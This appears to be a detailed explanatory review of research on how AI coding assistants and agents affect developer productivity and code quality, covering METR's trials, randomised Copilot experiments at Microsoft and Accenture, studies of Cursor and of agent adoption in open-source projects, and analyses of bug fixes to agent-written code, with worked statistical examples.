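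METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants. It describes its data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Developers and tasks missing from the data

After the first trial, one developer said they were unlikely to take part again because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. By the second trial this attitude had become common. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers, even though the developers could choose their own tasks.

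The lower pay probably also reduced participation. A developer might accept doing half of her tasks without AI for $150 an hour but not for $50. The fall in participation therefore can't be used to measure how much more useful AI had become, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take him 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI.

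An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks, of which seven would each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and three would each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. She submits only the seven, because random assignment could require her to do one of the other three without AI, which would take her 18 hours longer.

| Tasks included | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving in total hours | Saving by average log ratio |
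|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven she submits | 14 | 13.3 | 5% | 5% |
| All ten | 74 | 19.3 | 74% | 52% |

Randomisation gives the correct figure, 5%, for the seven tasks she submits, but that figure is almost no guide to her work as a whole.

The two savings for all ten tasks differ because one works with hours and the other with proportions. A total of hours gives each task a weight equal to its length. The three long tasks account for 60 of the 74 hours, or 81%, so their 90% saving dominates. An average of log ratios gives every task the same weight, whatever its length:

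average log ratio = [7 × ln(1.9 ÷ 2) + 3 × ln(2 ÷ 20)] ÷ 10 ≈ −0.727

saving = 1 − e^(−0.727) ≈ 52%

The long tasks now have a weight of 30%, so a simple average of the ten tasks' percentage savings would be 30.5%. Averaging the logarithms gives 52% instead, because it is equivalent to multiplying the time ratios together rather than adding them, which gives more influence to the tasks cut to a tenth of their original time. METR's regression also uses logarithms, so with many tasks in these proportions it would give about 52%. The two methods are certain to agree only if AI changes the time for every task by the same proportion.

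The 74% figure measures how much sooner the developer will finish this list. The 52% figure averages the proportional changes for each task, so a short task counts as much as a long one. As with the prototypes in the earlier example, neither figure measures the gain in the value of her work.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true saving, because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be those that gain most from AI. Nobody can tell from the data how much of the saving the estimates miss, though *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

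### Unfinished tasks and several agents at once

Developers limit what a trial can measure when they withhold tasks, and they can also distort its comparison of work with and without AI when they submit tasks but don't finish them. In the first trial, developers left similar numbers of tasks unfinished, 7 without AI and 6 with it. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed.

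Suppose the developer in the example submits many tasks of both kinds. She finishes every task when she can use AI, but gives up on the 20-hour tasks when she can't. Her finished tasks then average 1.93 hours with AI and 2 hours without it, an apparent time saving of 3.5%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as METR does, would raise this only to 5%, because she finished no long tasks without AI that could be compared with those she finished with it.

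Timing tasks has also become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take an hour by hand. She spends ten minutes writing instructions for an agent on the first task, then ten minutes instructing another agent on the second. Each agent works for 40 minutes, and she spends 15 minutes checking each result. She finishes both tasks after 80 minutes, including 30 minutes of waiting.

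If she times each task from start to finish, she records 65 and 70 minutes, or 135 minutes in total, so AI appears to have added 12.5% to the two hours the work would have taken by hand. But only 80 minutes passed from the start of the first task until both were done, a third less than by hand. If she used the 30-minute wait for other work and counts only her active time, the two tasks took 50 minutes, 58% less than by hand.

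METR's instructions for the first trial asked developers to report active time, but participants in the second trial said this was hard to do when they switched to something else while an agent worked. If a developer spends the wait on a task that she has to do without AI, the interruptions may also make that task take longer, and AI will then appear to save more time than it does. Recht described this kind of dependence between tasks, and it is a reason to doubt METR's view that its estimate is a lower bound.

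Some developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. The times understate AI's benefit if it leads developers to write more tests and overstate it if it leads them to accept worse code. METR judged these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks.

### Other designs

METR proposed six other ways to study the effect. The one closest to the original trial is a shorter, more intensive experiment, perhaps with higher pay. More people might agree to work without AI for a week than for several months. But developers can fit few long tasks into a week, and those may be the tasks where agents save the most time. Developers may also work differently than usual under such conditions.

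Researchers can give everyone a fixed task so that developers don't choose what to submit, but the result then depends on which task the researchers pick. METR has since tried this approach in its pilot with two Anthropic models.

METR already tests agents working alone, which requires no human participants. These tests measure what an agent can do, which only partly determines how much time it saves a developer. In preliminary tests on some of the projects from the first trial, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so someone would still have had to finish the work.

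Records of ordinary work cover far more people and tasks than any trial. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub. It is also exploring automated analysis of transcripts, which are logs of the messages between developers and agents. A transcript shows what a developer did with an agent, but not how long the work would have taken without one. METR (2026) also warns that such data typically suffer from selection effects.

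Surveys are inexpensive to run and can cover work that researchers could not randomise. In its May 2026 survey, METR asked developers separately how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. METR calls surveys "flawed but useful", mainly because people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately. The errors can be large, as participants in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

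The remaining option is to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This removes some of the incentive to hold back tasks, but it makes refusals more likely, because half of the participants would have to give up AI completely. It also requires many more people. Differences in skill largely cancel out when each developer works both with and without AI, but when different developers are compared, a larger sample is needed to average those differences out.

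## Company experiments that randomise access to the tools

Randomising developers instead of tasks requires many people, which large companies have. These companies also routinely record commits and pull requests. They can offer a tool to a randomly chosen group of developers and compare that group's output with the other developers' over weeks or months of ordinary work. But companies usually don't require anyone to use the tool, and many people ignore the offer.

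### Being offered a tool and using it

Suppose a company offers an assistant to 100 randomly chosen developers but not to another 100, and half of the first group use it. The developers inclined to use it are busier than average. They merge 12 pull requests a month without it and 14 with it, while everyone else merges 8 either way.

The group without the offer averages 10 pull requests, because half its members would have merged 12 and half 8. The group with the offer averages 11. The offer has therefore raised output by one pull request per person, or 10%. Since the developers who ignored the offer gained nothing, the whole difference must come from the half who used the tool:

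effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ difference in take-up = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 pull requests

Comparing users directly with non-users would give a difference of 6 pull requests (14 − 8), three times the true effect, because the users were busier to begin with.

Researchers call the effect of offering the tool the intention-to-treat effect. They call the effect of using it a local average treatment effect, because it applies only to developers whom the offer persuades to use the tool. The effect might be larger or smaller for developers who ignored the offer. The estimate of the effect of use also assumes that the offer changes output only through use of the tool, which may not hold if the offer comes with a training course or an enthusiastic manager.

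Low take-up also makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error (the typical size of chance error), so a company with half take-up needs four times as many developers to be as precise as one with full take-up. Such take-up is realistic. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a 2025 trial of Microsoft's Copilot for office work, people with access used the tool in 45% of weeks on average, and the figure ranged from 21% to 75% across firms.

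### Three experiments with an early Copilot

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The experiments tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it was an autocomplete tool. Two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

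Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022 with 1,746 developers and invited about half of them by email to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders the following February raised take-up to 42.5%, but in April the company opened Copilot to the control group, earlier than planned. Microsoft randomised about two-thirds of the developers by team, which reduces the problem in the earlier example, where an agent user's colleagues merged less because they had more to review.

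Accenture's experiment ran from July to December 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. The company gave 61% of them access, offered them training and asked managers to encourage use. Take-up passed 60%. The manufacturer invited all its 3,054 developers to use Copilot in autumn 2023 but randomised the order, so some teams got it up to six weeks before others.

After exclusions, 4,867 developers remained. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week, which the researchers treat as a measure of completed tasks. The estimates are for the effect of using the tools.

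| Company | Developers analysed | Rise in pull requests | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Weight in pooled figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Pooled | 4,867 | 26.08% | 10.3 | +6% to +46% | 100% |

Each company's weight in the pooled figure is proportional to 1 ÷ (standard error)², so noisier estimates count for less. The interval is:

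26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3 ≈ 5.9% to 46.3%

### Why thousands of developers gave an imprecise answer

The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but only 6% of the weight, because its teams differed in access for only a short time. Accenture had about a tenth as many developers as the manufacturer but five times the weight. The headline sample of 4,867 therefore makes the amount of evidence look larger than it is.

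Pull request counts are also erratic. Before the experiment, Microsoft's developers averaged about 0.86 a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49. In the data, individual developers completed none in 63% of weeks at Microsoft and 87% at Accenture. A few people finishing several in the same week can noticeably shift the average. Assigning access by team adds to the uncertainty because teammates share deadlines and projects, so their results aren't fully independent.

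Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will give a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error here is 10.3 percentage points, so the effect would have to be about 29%. If Copilot's true effect were 10%, the three experiments together would have had about a 16% chance of detecting it. They would also have overestimated it, because an estimate had to be at least about 20%, twice the true effect, to be significant.

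Offering the tool had a much smaller effect than using it. Before the control groups at Microsoft and Accenture gained access, offering Copilot raised pull requests by 4.7% (interval about −2% to 12%). Cui and colleagues note that this figure is more relevant for a manager who buys licences for everyone and lets people decide whether to use them. The effect of use matters more if the company pays only for what people use, or expects more people to adopt the tool.

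The 26% estimate also depends on the researchers' decision to give more weight to weeks when Copilot adoption differed most between the groups, such as March 2023 at Microsoft. This is sensible because a week in which both groups use Copilot equally provides no information about its effect. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate falls to 18.7%, with a standard error of 15.1, and the confidence interval includes zero. The public registration, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (Peng, 2024), dates from October 2024, after the experiments had ended, so it did not commit the researchers to a method before the data existed.

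Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis that ignored random assignment and compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who hadn't. This gave a rise of only 6.2%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%. The comparison is more precise because it uses every adoption, but selection effects could bias it, for instance if people tend to try Copilot in quiet periods. The two estimates needn't conflict, since a true effect of 8% would fit both intervals.

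The pooled figure excludes an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. The records of who used Copilot are incomplete. The experiment's estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Cui and colleagues explain in their online appendix why they don't trust this estimate. Including it would lower the pooled rise only to 21.3%.

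Results on the other measures were mixed. Commits rose by 13.6%, which could be due to chance. Builds, in which a developer compiles the code to see whether it works, rose by 38.4%, but this could mean either more work or more trial and error. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture and barely changed at Microsoft, where reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%. Gains appeared larger among newer and more junior staff.

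Together, the experiments are reasonable evidence that early Copilot increased the number of pull requests its users completed, but they don't show whether the increase was closer to 5% or 45%.

### Diaries, beliefs and activity records

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) combined random assignment with daily diaries, surveys and telemetry at a large software company in the summer of 2023. Diaries and surveys can help show why a tool helps or fails to, which a count of pull requests can't. The researchers randomly assigned engineers who were new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to work without generative AI. A third group of engineers, who already used Copilot, continued to use it.

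The final sample included only the 106 people who had kept at least one diary, completed the closing survey and followed their instructions: 35 new users, 29 controls and 42 existing users. About a quarter of the control group had tried generative AI anyway, and about a quarter of those assigned to Copilot never used it. Dropping these people weakens the random assignment, because those who follow instructions may differ from those who don't. The researchers had balanced the groups by gender, but women made up 10 of the 35 remaining new users and only 3 of the 29 controls. Keeping everyone and dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in take-up, as in the example above, would have avoided this problem.

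New users came to like the tools more and to find them more useful. Their average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and their average agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Neither their trust in the tools nor their ratings of how they felt at work changed detectably.

Butler and colleagues tested these changes within each group, but not whether the new users' beliefs changed more than the control group's. This matters because some beliefs shifted without Copilot. Both groups became more convinced that they had a unique set of technical skills, perhaps because of the constant news about AI that summer. That rise was only about a quarter of a point, so a similar drift probably wouldn't explain the much larger rise in liking the tools.

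The written answers were more positive than the ratings. When the closing survey asked how AI had changed the way people worked, 84% of the points they raised were positive, including faster work, less repetitive code and fewer web searches. But the question was worded as if something had changed, and most of the 94 people who answered it were not among the 35 new users. When asked how AI had affected their feelings about work, 38% reported no change, while others said they felt more satisfied or less bored. Some feared that companies would need fewer engineers.

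The telemetry covered the six weeks before the trial and the three weeks during it. A difference-in-differences analysis showed no significant change in code written, pull requests, or time spent developing. The estimated effect on pull requests was an increase of 0.1 (p = 0.9).

The diaries suggest some reasons. People with Copilot reported using AI on only 56% of the days they wrote about, often because they were in meetings, answering email or designing something. Several wrote that checking the suggestions took up the time they had saved. One complained that suggestions were "deceivingly smart", almost right except for something basic. Developers can also enjoy having a tool do the dull parts of their work even if they don't get more done.

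### Whether the trial could have detected a change

*Dear Diary* was far too small to show that output stayed the same. A rough calculation makes this clear. Suppose its participants' weekly pull requests varied as much as those of the Microsoft developers in the Copilot experiment, and that half of the variance came from lasting differences between people, which a before-and-after comparison removes. If the remaining variation is independent from week to week, then:

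variance within each person = 1.49² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.11

standard error = √[1.11 × (1/3 + 1/6) × (1/29 + 1/35)] ≈ 0.19 pull requests a week

The fractions 1/3 and 1/6 come from the three weeks during the trial and the six before it, and 1/29 and 1/35 come from the group sizes. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect would have to be 2.8 × 0.19 ≈ 0.52 pull requests a week, a rise of about 60% on an average of 0.86. The trial would probably have missed a gain of 26% or even 40%.

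Butler and colleagues say that the trial may have been too short and may have had too few people. They report a power of 1.0 for pull requests, but don't state the effect size this refers to, so the figure is hard to interpret. They suggest that future trials last six months to a year. That would give people time to learn the tool, but on the assumptions above, the smallest rise a six-month trial with the same 64 people could detect would still be about 39%. With around 350 people, a three-week trial could detect a rise of 26%, provided it appeared straight away.

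In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) describe field experiments as split between those that found no significant change in merged pull requests and one that found a significant rise. For these two studies, the split mostly reflects a difference in statistical power, because a trial that can reliably detect only very large effects doesn't contradict an estimate of 26%.

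### Agents and the shortage of control groups

These experiments provide little evidence about agents. A developer with an agent may take on work she would otherwise have skipped, so her pull requests may differ in size and value from her earlier ones. That would make the number of pull requests a less stable measure of output. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) treats agents as a second generation of tools and classes the 26% result as evidence about the first.

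Repeating the experiments with agents would require a group of developers to go without them, and companies already found it hard to withhold AI coding tools in 2023. Microsoft gave its control group Copilot early because some teams building AI products asked for it. According to Cui and colleagues, the length of each experiment depended partly on whether its organisers could persuade managers to wait, and the manufacturer would accept only a staggered rollout.

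Since then, many developers have become unwilling to work without AI, as METR found, and employers have started to demand that they use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a software company whose chief technology officer told several hundred engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on licences or spending. An experiment that withheld the tools from half of the engineers would have made this target harder to reach. Developers in a control group might also reasonably worry about their next appraisal. In a survey of 1,000 developers reported by Sugue (2026) in *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*, 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of their performance.

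Some companies will still withhold AI for a day. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a registered experiment at a large Indian IT firm, which switched off participants' usual AI tools without warning. The researchers randomised 6,806 employees but assigned only 849 to work without AI, and the rest to a weaker or stronger set of models. They never assigned staff who don't code to the group without AI, because they considered that unfair and demotivating. The experiment had to use assigned programming tasks to fit into a day, so it can't measure effects on ordinary work over several months.

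Companies can more easily randomise who gets a newer tool first, while everyone else keeps the old one. This measures only what the newer tool adds. Often they don't randomise at all. When Microsoft introduced command-line agents in early 2026, engineers chose whether to use them, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated the effect from records of the engineers' work. Engineers who didn't adopt the new agents still had access to autocomplete, chat and an agent inside their code editors.

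## Records of output and code quality after adoption

Without a randomly chosen control group, researchers have to build a comparison from records of work. These records include the code itself, so researchers can also check how its quality changed.

### Estimating what adopters would have done

Early adopters of a tool are rarely typical. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, than those who had been creating none. Heavy users of Copilot in the code editor had 83% higher odds than people who had never used it there.

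Difference-in-differences removes any gap between adopters and other developers that stays constant. Suppose adopters go from 12 pull requests a month to 15, while other developers go from 8 to 9. The adopters gained three and the others gained one, so the estimated effect is two. But the others' output grew by 12.5%. If the adopters' output would have grown by the same percentage without the tool, they would have reached 13.5, and the effect is only 1.5. When the groups start at different levels, the estimate therefore depends on whether researchers assume that both would have grown by the same number or by the same percentage. Many researchers analyse the logarithm of output, which assumes the same percentage.

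Neither calculation corrects for a busy period that begins when people adopt the tool, or for keen developers whose output was already rising faster than other people's. Either problem makes the tool look better than it is. If people try new tools when they have little else to do, that makes the tool look worse than it is.

### Command-line agents at Microsoft

Claude Code and Copilot CLI can edit files and run programs from a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Murphy-Hill and colleagues took 5 January 2026 as the start of Microsoft's rollout and followed engineers until 29 April. They defined adopters as engineers who used either tool in the first week and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before it. They excluded the most and least prolific 5%.

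To estimate what these engineers would have merged without the tools, the researchers sampled active engineers who never used either one. They divided this sample at random into ten groups and calculated each group's daily average of merged pull requests per person. A statistical model then used 461 days of records from before the rollout to find the combination of the ten series that best tracked the adopters' own output. Roughly:

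predicted output per adopter = baseline + w₁ × (output of group 1) + … + w₁₀ × (output of group 10)

The model predicted the adopters' output over the 115 days after the rollout by applying these weights to the ten groups' output over the same period. A public holiday or a company-wide deadline affects the ten groups too, so it also changes the prediction. The adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%).

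Adopters and non-adopters at Microsoft already had access to older AI tools, so the 24% is a gain on top of whatever those tools contributed. It therefore measures something different from the 26% found in the experiments with early Copilot.

The researchers also ran a placebo test using a false rollout date of 6 October 2025. A sound method should find no effect from a rollout that did not happen, and theirs estimated −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%. So the adopters were not already diverging from the prediction by close to 24% in the autumn.

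The test can't detect a difference that began in January, such as a busy phase for a product many adopters worked on. It would also miss a possible flaw in the control group, which includes only people who never used either tool. Engineers who kept coding all spring had more chances to try one, and so leave the control group, than engineers who went on leave or moved to jobs with less coding. If this lowered the control group's output, the prediction was too low and the estimated gain too high.

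The gain lasted for the four months of the study. It was 29.4% in February (17.7% to 44.4%) and 20.0% in March and April (7.4% to 35.9%). The intervals overlap so much that the decline could easily be chance, but the gain may also have been slowly shrinking.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter use. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use, and 50.1% more in weeks with five or more, than they did in weeks without the tools. This comparison controls for lasting differences between people and for anything that affected the whole company in a given week.

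Comparing an engineer's own weeks does not remove the other differences between those weeks. Suppose the agent has no effect, and an engineer uses it every day she codes and merges one pull request for every two days of coding. In a week with two days of coding and three of meetings, she uses the agent on two days and merges one pull request. In a week with five days of coding, she uses it on five days and merges two and a half, so her output is 150% higher even though the agent did not help. The researchers therefore describe their result as an association, and note that engineers may also have easier tasks in the weeks when they use the agents most.

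The same caution applies to their comparison of the two products. Engineers merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI through GitHub. They disclose this and say they were under no explicit pressure, but that their employment may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different work, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's systems better. Either could explain the gap even if Copilot CLI is not the better tool elsewhere.

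### Cursor in open-source projects

Researchers can examine the code in public GitHub projects as well as count the changes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can add a file of instructions for Cursor to their project, and the study used the first appearance of such a file as the date of adoption. It identified 806 projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, and half had three contributors or fewer.

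For comparison, the researchers chose 1,380 projects that had not visibly adopted Cursor. They used each project's age and activity, including its monthly activity over the previous six months, to estimate its probability of adopting Cursor. They then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar probability and the same main programming language. The monthly history matters because activity may be rising in one project and falling in another, even if both are equally active in a given month.

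A model fitted only to months without Cursor then predicted what each adopter would have done:

log(predicted outcome) = the project's usual level + changes common to all projects that month + adjustments for size, age and other features

If a project usually adds 1,000 lines a month, and projects in general add 10% more in March, the model predicts about 1,100 lines for March. If the project has adopted Cursor and adds 1,650 lines that month, the estimated effect is a 50% increase.

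In the first month after adoption, commits were 55% higher than predicted and lines added were several times higher. In the second month, commits were only 14.5% higher, and after that neither measure was significantly higher. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by 28.6% and commits by a statistically insignificant 2.6%.

Code quality stayed below its earlier level. He et al. measured it with SonarQube, a program that scans source code without running it and reports patterns that often cause trouble. Its warnings about possible faults, security problems and hard-to-maintain code rose by 30.3%. Code complexity, a score that increases with features such as nested conditions, rose by 41.6%. Duplicated code did not change significantly.

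The warnings and the complexity score are totals for the entire project, so a month of rapid coding raises them until someone removes or simplifies the code. He and colleagues attribute much of the increase to projects having more code. In a second model, which accounts for the project's size and pace of work, adopting Cursor made no difference to warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% figure better reflects how complicated the code was for its size, while 41.6% is closer to the total burden on the project's maintainers.

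Some warnings are false alarms. The complexity score reflects how hard code is for a person to read, which may matter less if agents do most of the later editing. Neither measure shows whether the program crashes or does what its users need.

### Agents in projects with and without AI editors

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to newer tools. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) They dated each project's adoption from its first pull request by an agent such as Codex, Devin or Claude Code, mostly between April and July 2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI editor from 117 in which someone had already used one, such as Cursor.

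The table compares their estimates with those for Cursor. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor (He and colleagues) | Agents, no earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) | Agents, earlier AI editor (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (−6% to +12%) | +36% (+23% to +51%) | +3% (−14% to +23%) |
| Lines added | +29% (+4% to +58%) | +77% (+44% to +116%) | −6% (−35% to +36%) |
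| Warnings | +30% (+18% to +44%) | +18% (+7% to +29%) | +19% (−5% to +49%) |
| Complexity | +42% (+27% to +57%) | +35% (+20% to +51%) | +43% (+14% to +79%) |

In projects where agents were the first visible AI tool, commits roughly doubled in the first month, and lines added stayed about 50% to 110% above the predicted level for the next six months. In projects that already had an AI editor, output rose only briefly. Six months after adoption, commits in those projects were about 35% below the predicted level and lines added were about 61% below. Complexity rose by a similar amount in both groups.

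Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a case of diminishing returns, in which the AI editor had already delivered most of the available gain. The difference in output between the two groups is too large to dismiss as chance, but the groups differed in more than their earlier use of AI. The projects with AI editors were much more popular and had a median of 740 pull requests, against 122 in the other group. Large projects may take longer to review an agent's changes, whatever tools their developers used before.

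The complexity of these larger projects was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request. An agent can't have caused that earlier increase, so at least part of the 43% probably reflects a difference between these projects and their controls. The estimate for projects new to AI is more trustworthy, although Agarwal and colleagues report some isolated differences before adoption as a general limitation of their study.

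### Why some gains faded and others lasted

Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that the gain they measured lasted partly because they studied better tools. Cursor's agent was new in late 2024, and the command-line agents of 2026 could do considerably more. Better tools are probably part of the explanation, but they can't be all of it, because the two groups in the agent study used the same generation of tools and the gain lasted in only one of them. Diminishing returns can't fully explain the difference either, because Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their editors for years and still gained from the new agents.

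He and colleagues consider whether the extra complexity slowed projects down. In their models, more complex code in one month led to fewer new lines in the next, and the coefficients show how large this effect would be. A 41.6% rise in complexity is 0.348 on the logarithmic scale, and the coefficient linking complexity to later output is −0.718:

reduction in lines added = 1 − e^(−0.718 × 0.348) ≈ 22%

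A 22% reduction is considerable, but in the same model Cursor's direct effect on lines added is +184%. Complexity would have to rise by more than 300% to cancel that increase. He et al. also conclude that complexity contributed to the fading but is unlikely to have caused all of it.

The researchers think many developers also stopped using Cursor. Volunteers can drop a tool that frustrates them, and the instruction file stays in the project even after everyone has gone back to working by hand. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files. But people edit those files when they are busy on the project, so the higher output may reflect how busy they were rather than the effect of Cursor. The figures on days of use at Microsoft have the same weakness.

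Differences in continued use could explain why gains lasted in the projects new to AI but faded in the Cursor projects, because the two studies selected projects differently. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with at least ten agent pull requests, which excludes many that tried an agent and gave up. The Cursor study by He and colleagues included any project with a Cursor file and enough GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects that interest them. Continued use explains less well why gains faded in projects with earlier AI editors, since those also had to have at least ten agent pull requests.

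The early jump may be partly misleading. A developer might add a Cursor file on the day she begins a burst of work she had already planned, and six months of earlier records would not show that plan. She might also test the tool by asking it for a large prototype, which adds thousands of lines in an afternoon. Such experiments affect the number of merged pull requests less, because a change usually has to be worth a colleague's time to review.

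No single explanation accounts for all these results. Microsoft's records are the most relevant for a company whose staff will keep using current agents, but they cover one firm over four months and include no measure of code quality.

### Detecting AI-written code

Instruction files and agent pull requests show that someone used an AI tool, but not how much. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, estimated the amount of use from the code itself. They trained a program to distinguish human-written Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) from AI-written ones.

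Most of the human examples were functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To produce AI examples that did the same jobs, one language model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one human-written and one AI-written function from outside its training data, the classifier would give the AI-written one the higher score about 96% of the time.

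Daniotti et al. analyzed code from about 160,000 developers in six countries, including 100,097 in the United States. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American developers at the end of 2024. They also compared each developer's output in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. A rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The gain came entirely from experienced developers.

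The 3.6% gain is far below the 24% at Microsoft, but a developer with 29% AI-written code in 2024 was mostly using autocomplete and chat. Errors in the classifier also shrink the estimate. If half of the variation in measured AI use were random error, the true gain would be about twice as large, or about 7%. Daniotti et al. show that correcting for such errors raises their estimates substantially, and they call the uncorrected figures likely lower bounds.

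These estimates are lower bounds only with respect to classification errors. A developer who starts a new project may write more routine code, which suits AI, and also commit more often than usual. That would produce a link between AI use and commits even if AI saved no time. The 3.6% figure is therefore weaker evidence about cause than a randomised trial would provide, despite the very large sample.

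Daniotti et al. nevertheless estimate that AI produced $23 billion to $38 billion worth of additional code a year in the United States. They multiply 3.6% by the annual labour cost of coding, which they put at between $637 billion and $1,063 billion. This assumes that the extra commits are as valuable as the others and that Python developers are typical. If AI raised output only in Python, the estimate would fall to between $4 billion and $6 billion. The study did not measure quality, so the extra commits could include repairs to earlier AI-written code.

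### Faults and follow-up fixes

Counting the changes that introduce bugs is a more direct way to compare quality. Researchers usually identify these changes by tracing the lines repaired in a later bug fix back to the commit that last changed them. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number written by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

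Such a count misses bugs that nobody has found or fixed. If fewer people use or examine the code that agents write, it will appear to contain fewer bugs. Agents may also get easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers gave them mostly repetitive, well-structured tasks, and people might also introduce fewer bugs on those tasks than they do in their average pull request.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, reached a less favourable result. They followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days and looked for later bug fixes that edited at least one of the same files. To decide whether each fix corrected the earlier change, two of the researchers labelled a sample of these pairs, and a language model then judged the rest. About 23% of merged agent pull requests had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one confirmed by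 this check.

The researchers compared agents with people only over a period for which they had records of both. In that period, 3.7% of agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39). In absolute terms, agents needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged changes.

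Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count a fix only if it arrives within 30 days, edits one of the same files and is labeled a bug fix. This measure misses faults that take three months to appear and faults that a developer corrects while adding a feature. A higher rate of fixes can also be a good sign, because if an agent can repair a small fault in ten minutes, a team may fix things it would otherwise have left alone.

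The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the researchers studied different projects and defined a fault differently. Together they make it unlikely that faults are very common in merged agent changes, but leave open whether faults are somewhat more common in those changes than in human ones. Both results exclude rejected pull requests, so they cover only the agents' work that reviewers accepted.

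### Who does the later work

The agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes to agent pull requests, while people opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. People opened 89% of the fixes to human changes, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents, like people, largely fix their own work.

The records show who wrote a fix, but someone else may have done most of the work. Suppose a customer reports that discount codes have stopped working. A developer spends an hour finding the cause, then tells a coding agent what to change, and the agent opens a pull request five minutes later. The records attribute this fix to the agent.

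In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked files that agents had created and found that people made about 83% of the later changes. Most of those changes extended features, and a minority fixed bugs. So an agent can write most of the quick repairs to its own pull requests while people make most of the later changes to the files it created.

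Sawada and colleagues also found that agent-created files were changed less often than human-created ones, and that the changes were smaller. The files may have worked well from the start, but developers may also avoid editing code they find hard to understand, or the project may never use some of the files.

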